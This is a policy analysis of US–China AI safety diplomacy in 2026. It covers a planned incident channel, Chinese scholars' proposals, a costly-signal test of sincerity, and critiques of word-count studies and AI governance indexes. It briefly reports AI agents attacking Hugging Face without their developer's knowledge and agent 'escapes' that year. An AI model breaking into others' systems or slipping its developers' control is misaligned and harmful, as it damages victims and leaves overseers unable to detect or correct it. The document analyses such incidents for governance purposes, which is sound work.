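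Describing the results, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and told a reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. VOA reports that at the APEC summit itself, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". These remarks are compatible if he means light rules that the two countries set for themselves, but neither government has published any such rules.

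The exchange that the September texts promised for November was to be between officials, separate from the presidents' meeting. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), from Taiwan, reported that the two sides had confirmed it for November 27 and were preparing it within the trade consultations. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri (2026) was still proposing topics for it in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*. He thought the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

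The exchange was announced in advance, but no confirmed account of it had appeared by early December, so it is not publicly known whether it took place, who led it or what it produced. He Lifeng and Bessent led the September round and would be the obvious choices to lead this one. The officials may have met quietly or postponed the round until after the mid-December G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again.

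### How an incident channel would work

Some commentators compare the planned channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, Berkowitz writes. The comparison makes it sound simple, but for a warning about AI to reach the other capital in time, several people have to act in order:

1. The developer notices that its system has done something dangerous and works out what happened.
2. The developer tells its own government.
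3. An official decides that the incident is serious enough to pass on.
4. A duty officer sends the message to a known counterpart, who is awake and can read it.
5. The receiving government judges whether to believe the message, then warns the companies or agencies at risk.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows how the first step can go wrong. OpenAI's agents attacked between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. According to OpenAI's August report, the company did not find out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, Washington would not have known to warn Beijing for a week after the attack.

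A channel could still have helped by giving Beijing a way to ask Washington what was happening. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, points out that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack. An honest reply of "we don't know yet, but we are looking" might be enough to prevent retaliation.

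No public text specifies what would trigger a message. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Each government already has material it could use to answer this. CAISI defined an "SI control incident" in October, and TC260's emergency guide grades AI incidents by severity. The two do not fit together well, because CAISI's definition leaves out hijacked agents and TC260's guide includes many attacks, though the difference would hardly matter to a hospital harmed in an incident.

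In *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, Wang Zhiyuan (2026) reports that the governments also disagree about who decides whether a threat is serious. He gives no source, but the problem is real. If the country where the incident began decides alone, it can keep quiet about it. If the other country can demand an explanation at any time, it can use the channel to seek information about its rival's models.

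Wang also retells a September CNN story that shows how awkward the choice could be. American special-operations analysts used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship during the conflict with Iran, and it wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Aircraft were already in the air to support a boarding when a senior analyst reread the report and saw it was baseless. An incident channel is meant for this sort of danger, but it seems unlikely that an American officer would call Beijing to describe it. Wang suggests that the story led to the September agreement. The dates are close, but Bessent had been promising AI talks since May.

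Domestic reporting rules also require too little for the second step. Federal law does not require a developer to tell Washington that it has lost control of an agent. California's SB 53 requires some reports to a state office, but it might not have covered the July attack. In China, the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to report security incidents, but the guide written for generative AI is voluntary. In December, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, proposed compulsory incident reporting for AI like that in civil aviation, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Compulsory reporting in both countries would help the channel more than another summit would.

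EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would run the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Treasury negotiated the channel, but would need help to interpret an AI agent's logs at short notice. Either government could also refuse to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China refused.

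The victim might not believe even a message sent quickly, because a government whose hackers had been caught could also claim that an AI agent had run out of control. The best evidence would be the agent's logs, but those could reveal what the model can do. The channel therefore needs an agreement on what evidence each side will show the other, and no such agreement is public.

### What Chinese scholars want from the talks

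Around the May summit, Chinese scholars published proposals, which AI Safety in China summarised. The scholars do not speak for the state, but several work at institutes that advise it.

Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic". She wants narrow cooperation on shared risks, including technical exchanges on safety tests, exercises in which officials rehearse an AI crisis, and a common vocabulary. She also made an early argument for the incident channel, warning that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

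Sun Chenghao, at the same centre, wants to extend the Lima statement to other nuclear powers and add working procedures for judging the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. He thinks a total ban on AI in those systems is unrealistic, and says the two sides would need red lines that both accept. His list of non-military subjects includes loss of control over AI agents, misuse by terrorists, deepfakes and employment.

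Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sets firmer conditions. She accepts exchanges on incident reports, testing methods and red-teaming if they are mutual, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. She wants the talks to be limited to high-risk subjects and global governance to be open to developing countries. She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers.

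An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign-policy think tank, gives the strongest warning about the danger. It cites the Mythos model and says that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It also argues that only the United States and China can lead the world towards effective rules.

These proposals have more to do with catastrophic risk than either government's September text does. Some conditions also serve Chinese interests. For example, Cai's list includes cloud services, and Chinese companies rent computing power abroad that they cannot buy at home.

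### The case against Beijing

A cynic would say that China talks about AI safety to get chips and prestige. The Chinese delegation in Geneva brought up American restrictions, and Xi complained about them in his Shanghai speech, next to his sentence on human control. Summits with AI on the agenda also give Beijing a reason to keep dealing with Trump, who is friendlier to China than his own departments are. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times (*Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*) that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls", and that Xi's officials should negotiate "night and day" with the sympathetic parts of Trump's team.

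China gains prestige simply by negotiating with Washington as one of two AI powers. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, said Xi's aim in the three summits was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking", according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. China also objected on November 16 when the United States signed an AI declaration with nine other countries. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said countries should not form exclusive circles in AI, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026).

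If China was cooperating on AI to get looser chip controls, though, it has had little success. Greer said before the September agreement that chip controls were not on the agenda, according to Wang, and the Chinese came anyway. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips and on renting them in foreign data centres. China threatened countermeasures but still promised more cooperation on AI. It has not always kept such disputes separate from cooperation. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

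Chinese experts also seem to be truly worried about AI but even keener to develop it, rather than trying to trick America into slowing down. If they wanted America to slow down, they could have applauded when Amodei and Altman again urged caution on November 30. Instead, at a forum in Hong Kong that week, Gao Wen, the computer scientist who warned of human extinction in 2023, said that "development is above everything" and that regulators should target systems able to exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Xue Lan said that recursive self-improvement had already begun, but he preferred continuous checks on models to a slowdown. DonanımHaber reports that the panel still favoured working with the United States on safety.

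### The case against Washington

Some suspect that the United States wants rules that keep it ahead, and Bessent has come close to saying so. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that in May he said the "wholesome discussions" with China were happening because "we are in the lead". He doubted that the talks would be happening if China were that far ahead. In November he said that the United States "must stay ahead", and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

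The American agenda would also burden Chinese companies more than American ones. Keeping powerful models from non-state actors is a sensible response to the risk of bioweapons, but it would most affect open-weight models, which are the main export of Chinese AI companies. American companies already keep their best weights private. Bessent made a commercial motive easier to believe when he told CNBC, according to Frudd, that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models", although in September he had blamed OpenAI's managers for the best-known AI attack of the year.

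The United States doesn't need safety talks to protect its lead in AI, because it has chip controls, which it tightened that same week without asking China. If it were interested only in winning, it could have kept refusing to talk, as it did in 2025. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to approve the talks. On this view, the lead makes talks politically safe, but protecting it isn't necessarily their purpose. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely" in the near future.

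The incident channel is the hardest part of the agenda to explain as an American attempt to stay ahead of China. American companies run the most capable agents, and the escapes that became public in the summer of 2026 involved their agents. If the channel worked as described, the United States would probably have more incidents to report than China at first.

### Applying the costly-signal test

The idea of a costly signal, an act that someone without the concern would not pay for, can be written down simply. Let *C* be what an act costs a government, *R* the value it puts on reducing catastrophic risk, and *B* everything else it gains, such as prestige, chips or a longer lead. The government acts if

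*B* + *R* > *C*.

A government that does not care about catastrophe has an *R* of zero, so it acts only if *B* > *C*. Acting therefore proves concern only when *B* < *C*, meaning the government would lose by acting if the danger were not real.

| Act | Cost | Gain without any concern about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept the Lima statement (2024) | Almost none for the United States, slight for China | Reputation for restraint |
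| China keeps talking as chip rules tighten (2026) | A weaker protest | Access to Trump before the next decision on chips |
| The United States tightens chip rules (2026) | Lost sales and Chinese retaliation | A longer lead |
| Both promise an incident channel (2026) | None until someone has to use it | Praise, and warnings from the other side |
| Both accept human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent (2026) | None while "major" is undefined | Praise |

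No act in the table passes the test. The chip rules are expensive, but the United States would have reason to impose them even if AI were perfectly safe. The same is true of China's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, which Bessent attributes to China's efforts to build its own. The other acts require so little effort or sacrifice that even a government indifferent to catastrophic risk could do them.

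Attending talks is weak evidence that a government is sincere, but it is still evidence. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that a government is equally likely to be sincere or pretending. If a sincere government would attend talks 95 per cent of the time and a pretender 90 per cent, attendance raises the probability of sincerity from 50 to about 51 per cent. Now suppose the government reports a serious accident by one of its own companies before anyone else finds out. If a sincere government would do this 40 per cent of the time and a pretender 5 per cent, the probability rises to about 89 per cent. These percentages are invented, but they show why the other side would learn more from one such report than from a long series of meetings.

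The two governments' domestic actions offer better possible evidence that they would accept losses to reduce AI risk than their diplomacy does. The reported export controls on Mythos and Fable cost an American company sales, and China's draft controls on AI exports would cost Chinese companies sales. But both also keep technology from foreigners, which may be their main purpose. The company pauses of 2026 come closest to showing that kind of willingness, but the companies chose them, not the governments.

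In some cases the test cannot show, even in principle, whether a government is sincere. Outsiders have to guess *B*, and Garcia Herrero's reading of Chinese policy shows how easily it can grow. Xi may have been hoping for Trump's help against Washington's controls, so staying in the talks as those controls tighten may not be a sacrifice. The test also treats a government as one person. Bessent negotiated the channel while the Commerce Department wrote the new chip rules, and he had publicly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Lutnick over chip restrictions. Both men say they follow Trump, so whether "Washington" is sincere may depend on which of them he listened to most recently.

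A government may also both fear runaway agents and want to win the race, in which case *B* and *R* are both large. Most of the evidence from 2026 fits this description for both countries. Such a government would keep an agreement while doing so required little sacrifice, but might drop it when a rival caught up, even if it sincerely feared the danger.

Some future acts would be better evidence of which reading is right. The two governments could name the offices at each end of the channel, define what counts as an incident and require their developers to report incidents. These steps would create work and embarrassment and earn little diplomatic credit. China could accept outside tests of an open-weight model before its release, with no concession on chips in return. The United States could tell Beijing about an American accident before it reached the press.

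## Scores and rankings that compare the two countries

The published studies below quantify countries' approaches to AI, but none directly measures whether the United States or China pays more attention to catastrophic risk. They count words in policy documents, check whether laws and institutions exist, or combine many such measures into one score. Their results can still be useful to readers who know what the researchers counted and how they weighted it.

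### Counting the words around "safety"

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts on AI from the European Union, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025. They name only a few of the documents, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's 2023 executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Their software moved a window 15 terms wide through the texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together. For each pair of terms *x* and *y*, it then calculated a score called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

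NPMI = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain *x*, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both *x* and *y*. The score is 0 if the two terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they only appear together.

For example, the published figures imply about 2,000 windows for the American texts. "Safety" appears in 280 of them and "robustness" in 15. By chance, about two windows would contain both terms, but 14 do, which gives a score of 0.38. The table lists the five terms most closely associated with "safety" in the American texts and with *anquan* in the Chinese ones.

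| United States: term | Score | Windows with the term | China: term | Score | Windows with the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 0.383 | 15 | Stability | 0.242 | 135 |
| Reliability | 0.342 | 15 | Evaluation or testing | 0.226 | 105 |
| Risk mitigation | 0.225 | 30 | Rights and interests | 0.225 | 75 |
| Auditor | 0.225 | 30 | Threatening nature | 0.214 | 60 |
| Freedom | 0.216 | 53 | Principles | 0.202 | 120 |

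In the EU texts, the closest term to "safety" is "health". Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things. In their view, the EU treats AI as a product that needs a certificate, the United States as a system that engineers should make reliable, and China as infrastructure that the state must keep stable.

The evidence for the American part of this conclusion is very weak. When a window moves one term at a time, a single mention of a word falls into 15 successive windows. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in exactly 15 windows, so each word seems to occur about once in the processed American texts. The evidence for the Chinese part is firmer, since "stability" occurs at least nine times in the Chinese texts, but the word doesn't always refer to social order. For example, the Interim Measures on generative AI require providers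 to offer safe, stable and continuous service, which is mainly about keeping a product running.

*Anquan* appears in more than a third of all the Chinese windows, so even a term that always appeared with it could not score very high. The higher American scores therefore do not show that "safety" is more closely associated with other terms than *anquan* is, either. In the Chinese texts, 95 per cent of the windows with "stability" also contain *anquan*, and in the American texts, 93 per cent of those with "robustness" contain "safety".

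A simple count of mentions is even more misleading. *Anquan* appears 196 times in the Chinese texts and "safety" 26 times in the American ones, which could be taken to mean that Chinese officials talk about safety seven times as much. But *anquan* also means security, and "security" appears another 25 times in the American texts. The processed Chinese sample is also about three times as large. After adjusting for both, the Chinese texts use these terms about a quarter more often than the American ones.

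Even a perfect count would show which ideas officials connect with safety, not how worried they are. An official who feared an engineered pandemic and one who had never thought about it could both write that AI should be robust and reliable. None of the 20 closest terms in either country's list names a weapon or AI escaping human control. The American sample also includes Biden's revoked order, so the result partly describes a policy the United States had dropped. Guo and Zhang caution that policy texts don't show how officials enforce them.

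In the doctoral dissertation *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), Du found that binding legislation made up 37.9 per cent of mentions of regulatory approaches in Chinese texts. This shows that the Chinese documents favour law over other methods, but it does not show which dangers the law covers.

### Indexes of strength, readiness and governance

Many well-known AI indexes measure how well a country can build or use AI. Stanford University's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) ranked the United States first for 2023, with 70.06 points, largely for its research, companies and investment.

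The United States scored 0.771 and China 0.635 for the same year on the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, as quoted in *Who Can Change Course?* (2026). The index covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, so a country could raise its score by expanding broadband access without paying more attention to catastrophic risk.

The AI Governance International Evaluation (AGILE) Index is more relevant to the subject. Its first edition, in February 2024, gave China 68.5 points and the United States slightly more than 70, according to Asia News Network's *AI index ranking reflects China’s strength in AI governance* (2024). According to the Global Times, it covered 14 countries: the G7, the five original BRICS members, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States came first, but Zawya's *China emerges as leader in AI development and governance*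 presented the result as a Chinese success.

The index combines 39 measures of AI governance in general, so a lead of about two points is almost no evidence of which country pays more attention to catastrophic risk. Its lead author was Zeng Yi of the Beijing safety institute. That doesn't make the scores wrong, and a team that wanted to flatter China could have ranked it first, but an American team might have chosen different measures.

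The *Global Index for AI Safety*, a safety edition, followed in February 2025. In the foreword, Zeng describes it as a tool to help countries recognise their deficiencies. According to a summary by the Luxembourg bankers' association ABBL, the index covers 40 countries and has six pillars, one of them on preventing existential risk. ABBL reports a widespread lack of preparation for such risks. If the six pillars counted equally, a country could score zero on existential risk and still get 83 points out of 100.

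### The World Internet Conference's 24 countries

The most detailed recent assessment is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. Zeng led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and everyone in the writing group works at a Chinese institution. The contributors include CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, along with experts from Britain, France and elsewhere, but no American developer of frontier models.

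The researchers assessed each country in four steps:

1. They looked for public evidence on 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents.
2. They grouped the answers into 22 indicators.
3. They gave the country a tier on each indicator, from S (the best) through A, B and C to D, according to which key conditions it met.
4. They sorted the indicators into six dimensions and counted how often countries reached tier S or A, which they call "relatively stable arrangements".

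| Dimension | Assessments in tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% |
| Risk monitoring, early warning and response | 44% |
| Coordinated governance and capacity building | 41% |
| Verification and compliance | 36% |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% |

Governments have therefore found it easier to set up bodies and write standards than to test models or check compliance. These percentages cover all 24 countries, including some, such as Ethiopia and Egypt, that have no frontier developer, so we can learn little from them about the United States or China. The authors publish no total score for any country and warn against reading the results as a "judgment or ranking of any country's AI governance capacity".

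The index lists five indicators as especially relevant to catastrophic risk. Eleven of the 24 countries reached the top two tiers for safety research, ten for independent verification, seven for sharing risk information across borders and five for control over deployment. Fewer than 40 per cent reached those tiers for red-teaming and similar tests. But none of the 130 questions is specifically about help with biological weapons or AI escaping human control, so measures aimed at other risks can count. For example, China's filing procedure should satisfy the question about "approval, licensing or filing", even though the tests involved are mainly about content.

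The counting rules help each country in different areas. State laws can count, so the United States should get credit for California's SB 53, which creates a legal duty to report AI incidents. China can't get credit for its general duty to report cybersecurity incidents, because only rules that mention AI can count.

The tiers also hide differences among the leading countries. To reach tier S for red-teaming, a country needs published test results for specific models, published results for whole systems or agents, and some arrangement for assessing models before release. A country with one good example of each gets the same tier as a country with a hundred. Classified tests by the NSA and unpublished tests by Chinese laboratories don't count, and the paper acknowledges that a "No" only means no evidence was found.

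The assessment is more careful than most to distinguish written policy from actual performance. For questions about implementation, the researchers required a record of an inspection, exercise or response since January 2024, and did not accept a rule on its own. They stopped collecting evidence on August 31, 2026, so the tiers do not reflect the White House Accord, China's proposed export controls or TC260's third framework, which all came in the following seven weeks.

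The report's text may be better evidence of attention in China than its tiers are. The authors write that there are no rigorous scientific guarantees that superintelligence would remain controllable, and that developers should be cautious with such systems until they have established adequate safety. A conference organised by China's AI regulator published this text, although the authors say that it does not represent any country's position.

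### How the weights decide the winner

Adding the tiers together would have required deciding how much each indicator matters. An example with two imaginary countries and invented scores from 0 to 100 shows how much that decision affects the total. Country A has strong official statements and many rules, while Country B does more testing and research.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 90 | 40 |
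| Rules | 80 | 50 |
| Testing | 30 | 80 |
| Research | 40 | 70 |
| Total if all four count equally | 60 | 60 |
| Total if statements and rules count for 70% | 70 | 54 |
| Total if testing and research count for 70% | 50 | 66 |

The countries tie if statements, rules, testing and research are weighted equally. Changing only the weights puts A ahead by 16 points if statements and rules together make up 70 per cent of the total, or B ahead by 16 if testing and research do.

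More generally, if statements and rules have a combined weight of *w*, split equally between them, and testing and research split the rest equally, Country A's total is 35 + 50*w* and Country B's is 75 − 30*w*. A leads whenever *w* is more than one half. Each percentage point of weight moved between the two pairs changes the gap by 0.8 points, so moving 2.5 percentage points would erase a two-point lead like the one in the first AGILE index.

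Giving every indicator the same weight doesn't avoid the problem. A research team might have ten indicators for statements and rules but five for testing and research simply because laws are easier to find than test results. Equal weighting would then set *w* at two thirds, and Country A would win by 68 to 55.

The method of combining the scores also affects the ranking. In an ordinary average, a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another. This is often inappropriate for catastrophic risk, since a regulator with the power to block a dangerous model achieves little if nobody can recognise one. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, penalises low scores more heavily. It breaks the tie in the example, giving B 58 points and A 54. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) acknowledges a related problem, that a country whose government seriously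 misuses AI may still score relatively well on other dimensions.

Neither the United States nor China does at least as well as the other on every measure, so their ranking can change with the weight given to each one. For instance, China has stronger national powers to block a service offered to the public, while the American government has published more detailed tests of named models.

### Using a score without being misled

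Separate findings for statements, binding rules, testing, research and money, each with a date, are more practical than a single total because they let readers decide which matter most. A reader who cares most about stopping a dangerous release can look at legal powers, and one who wants to know whether anyone would notice the danger can look at tests.

When only a single score is available, it helps to ask who chose the weights, whether they had a reason to prefer one result, and whether they measured documents or performance. A law requiring tests is a document, and a published test result shows that someone did the work, but neither shows that the model is safe. Comparisons of company grades also depend on which companies are included, since DeepSeek and the American company xAI both received an F in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Comparisons of paper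 counts depend on the choice of denominator.
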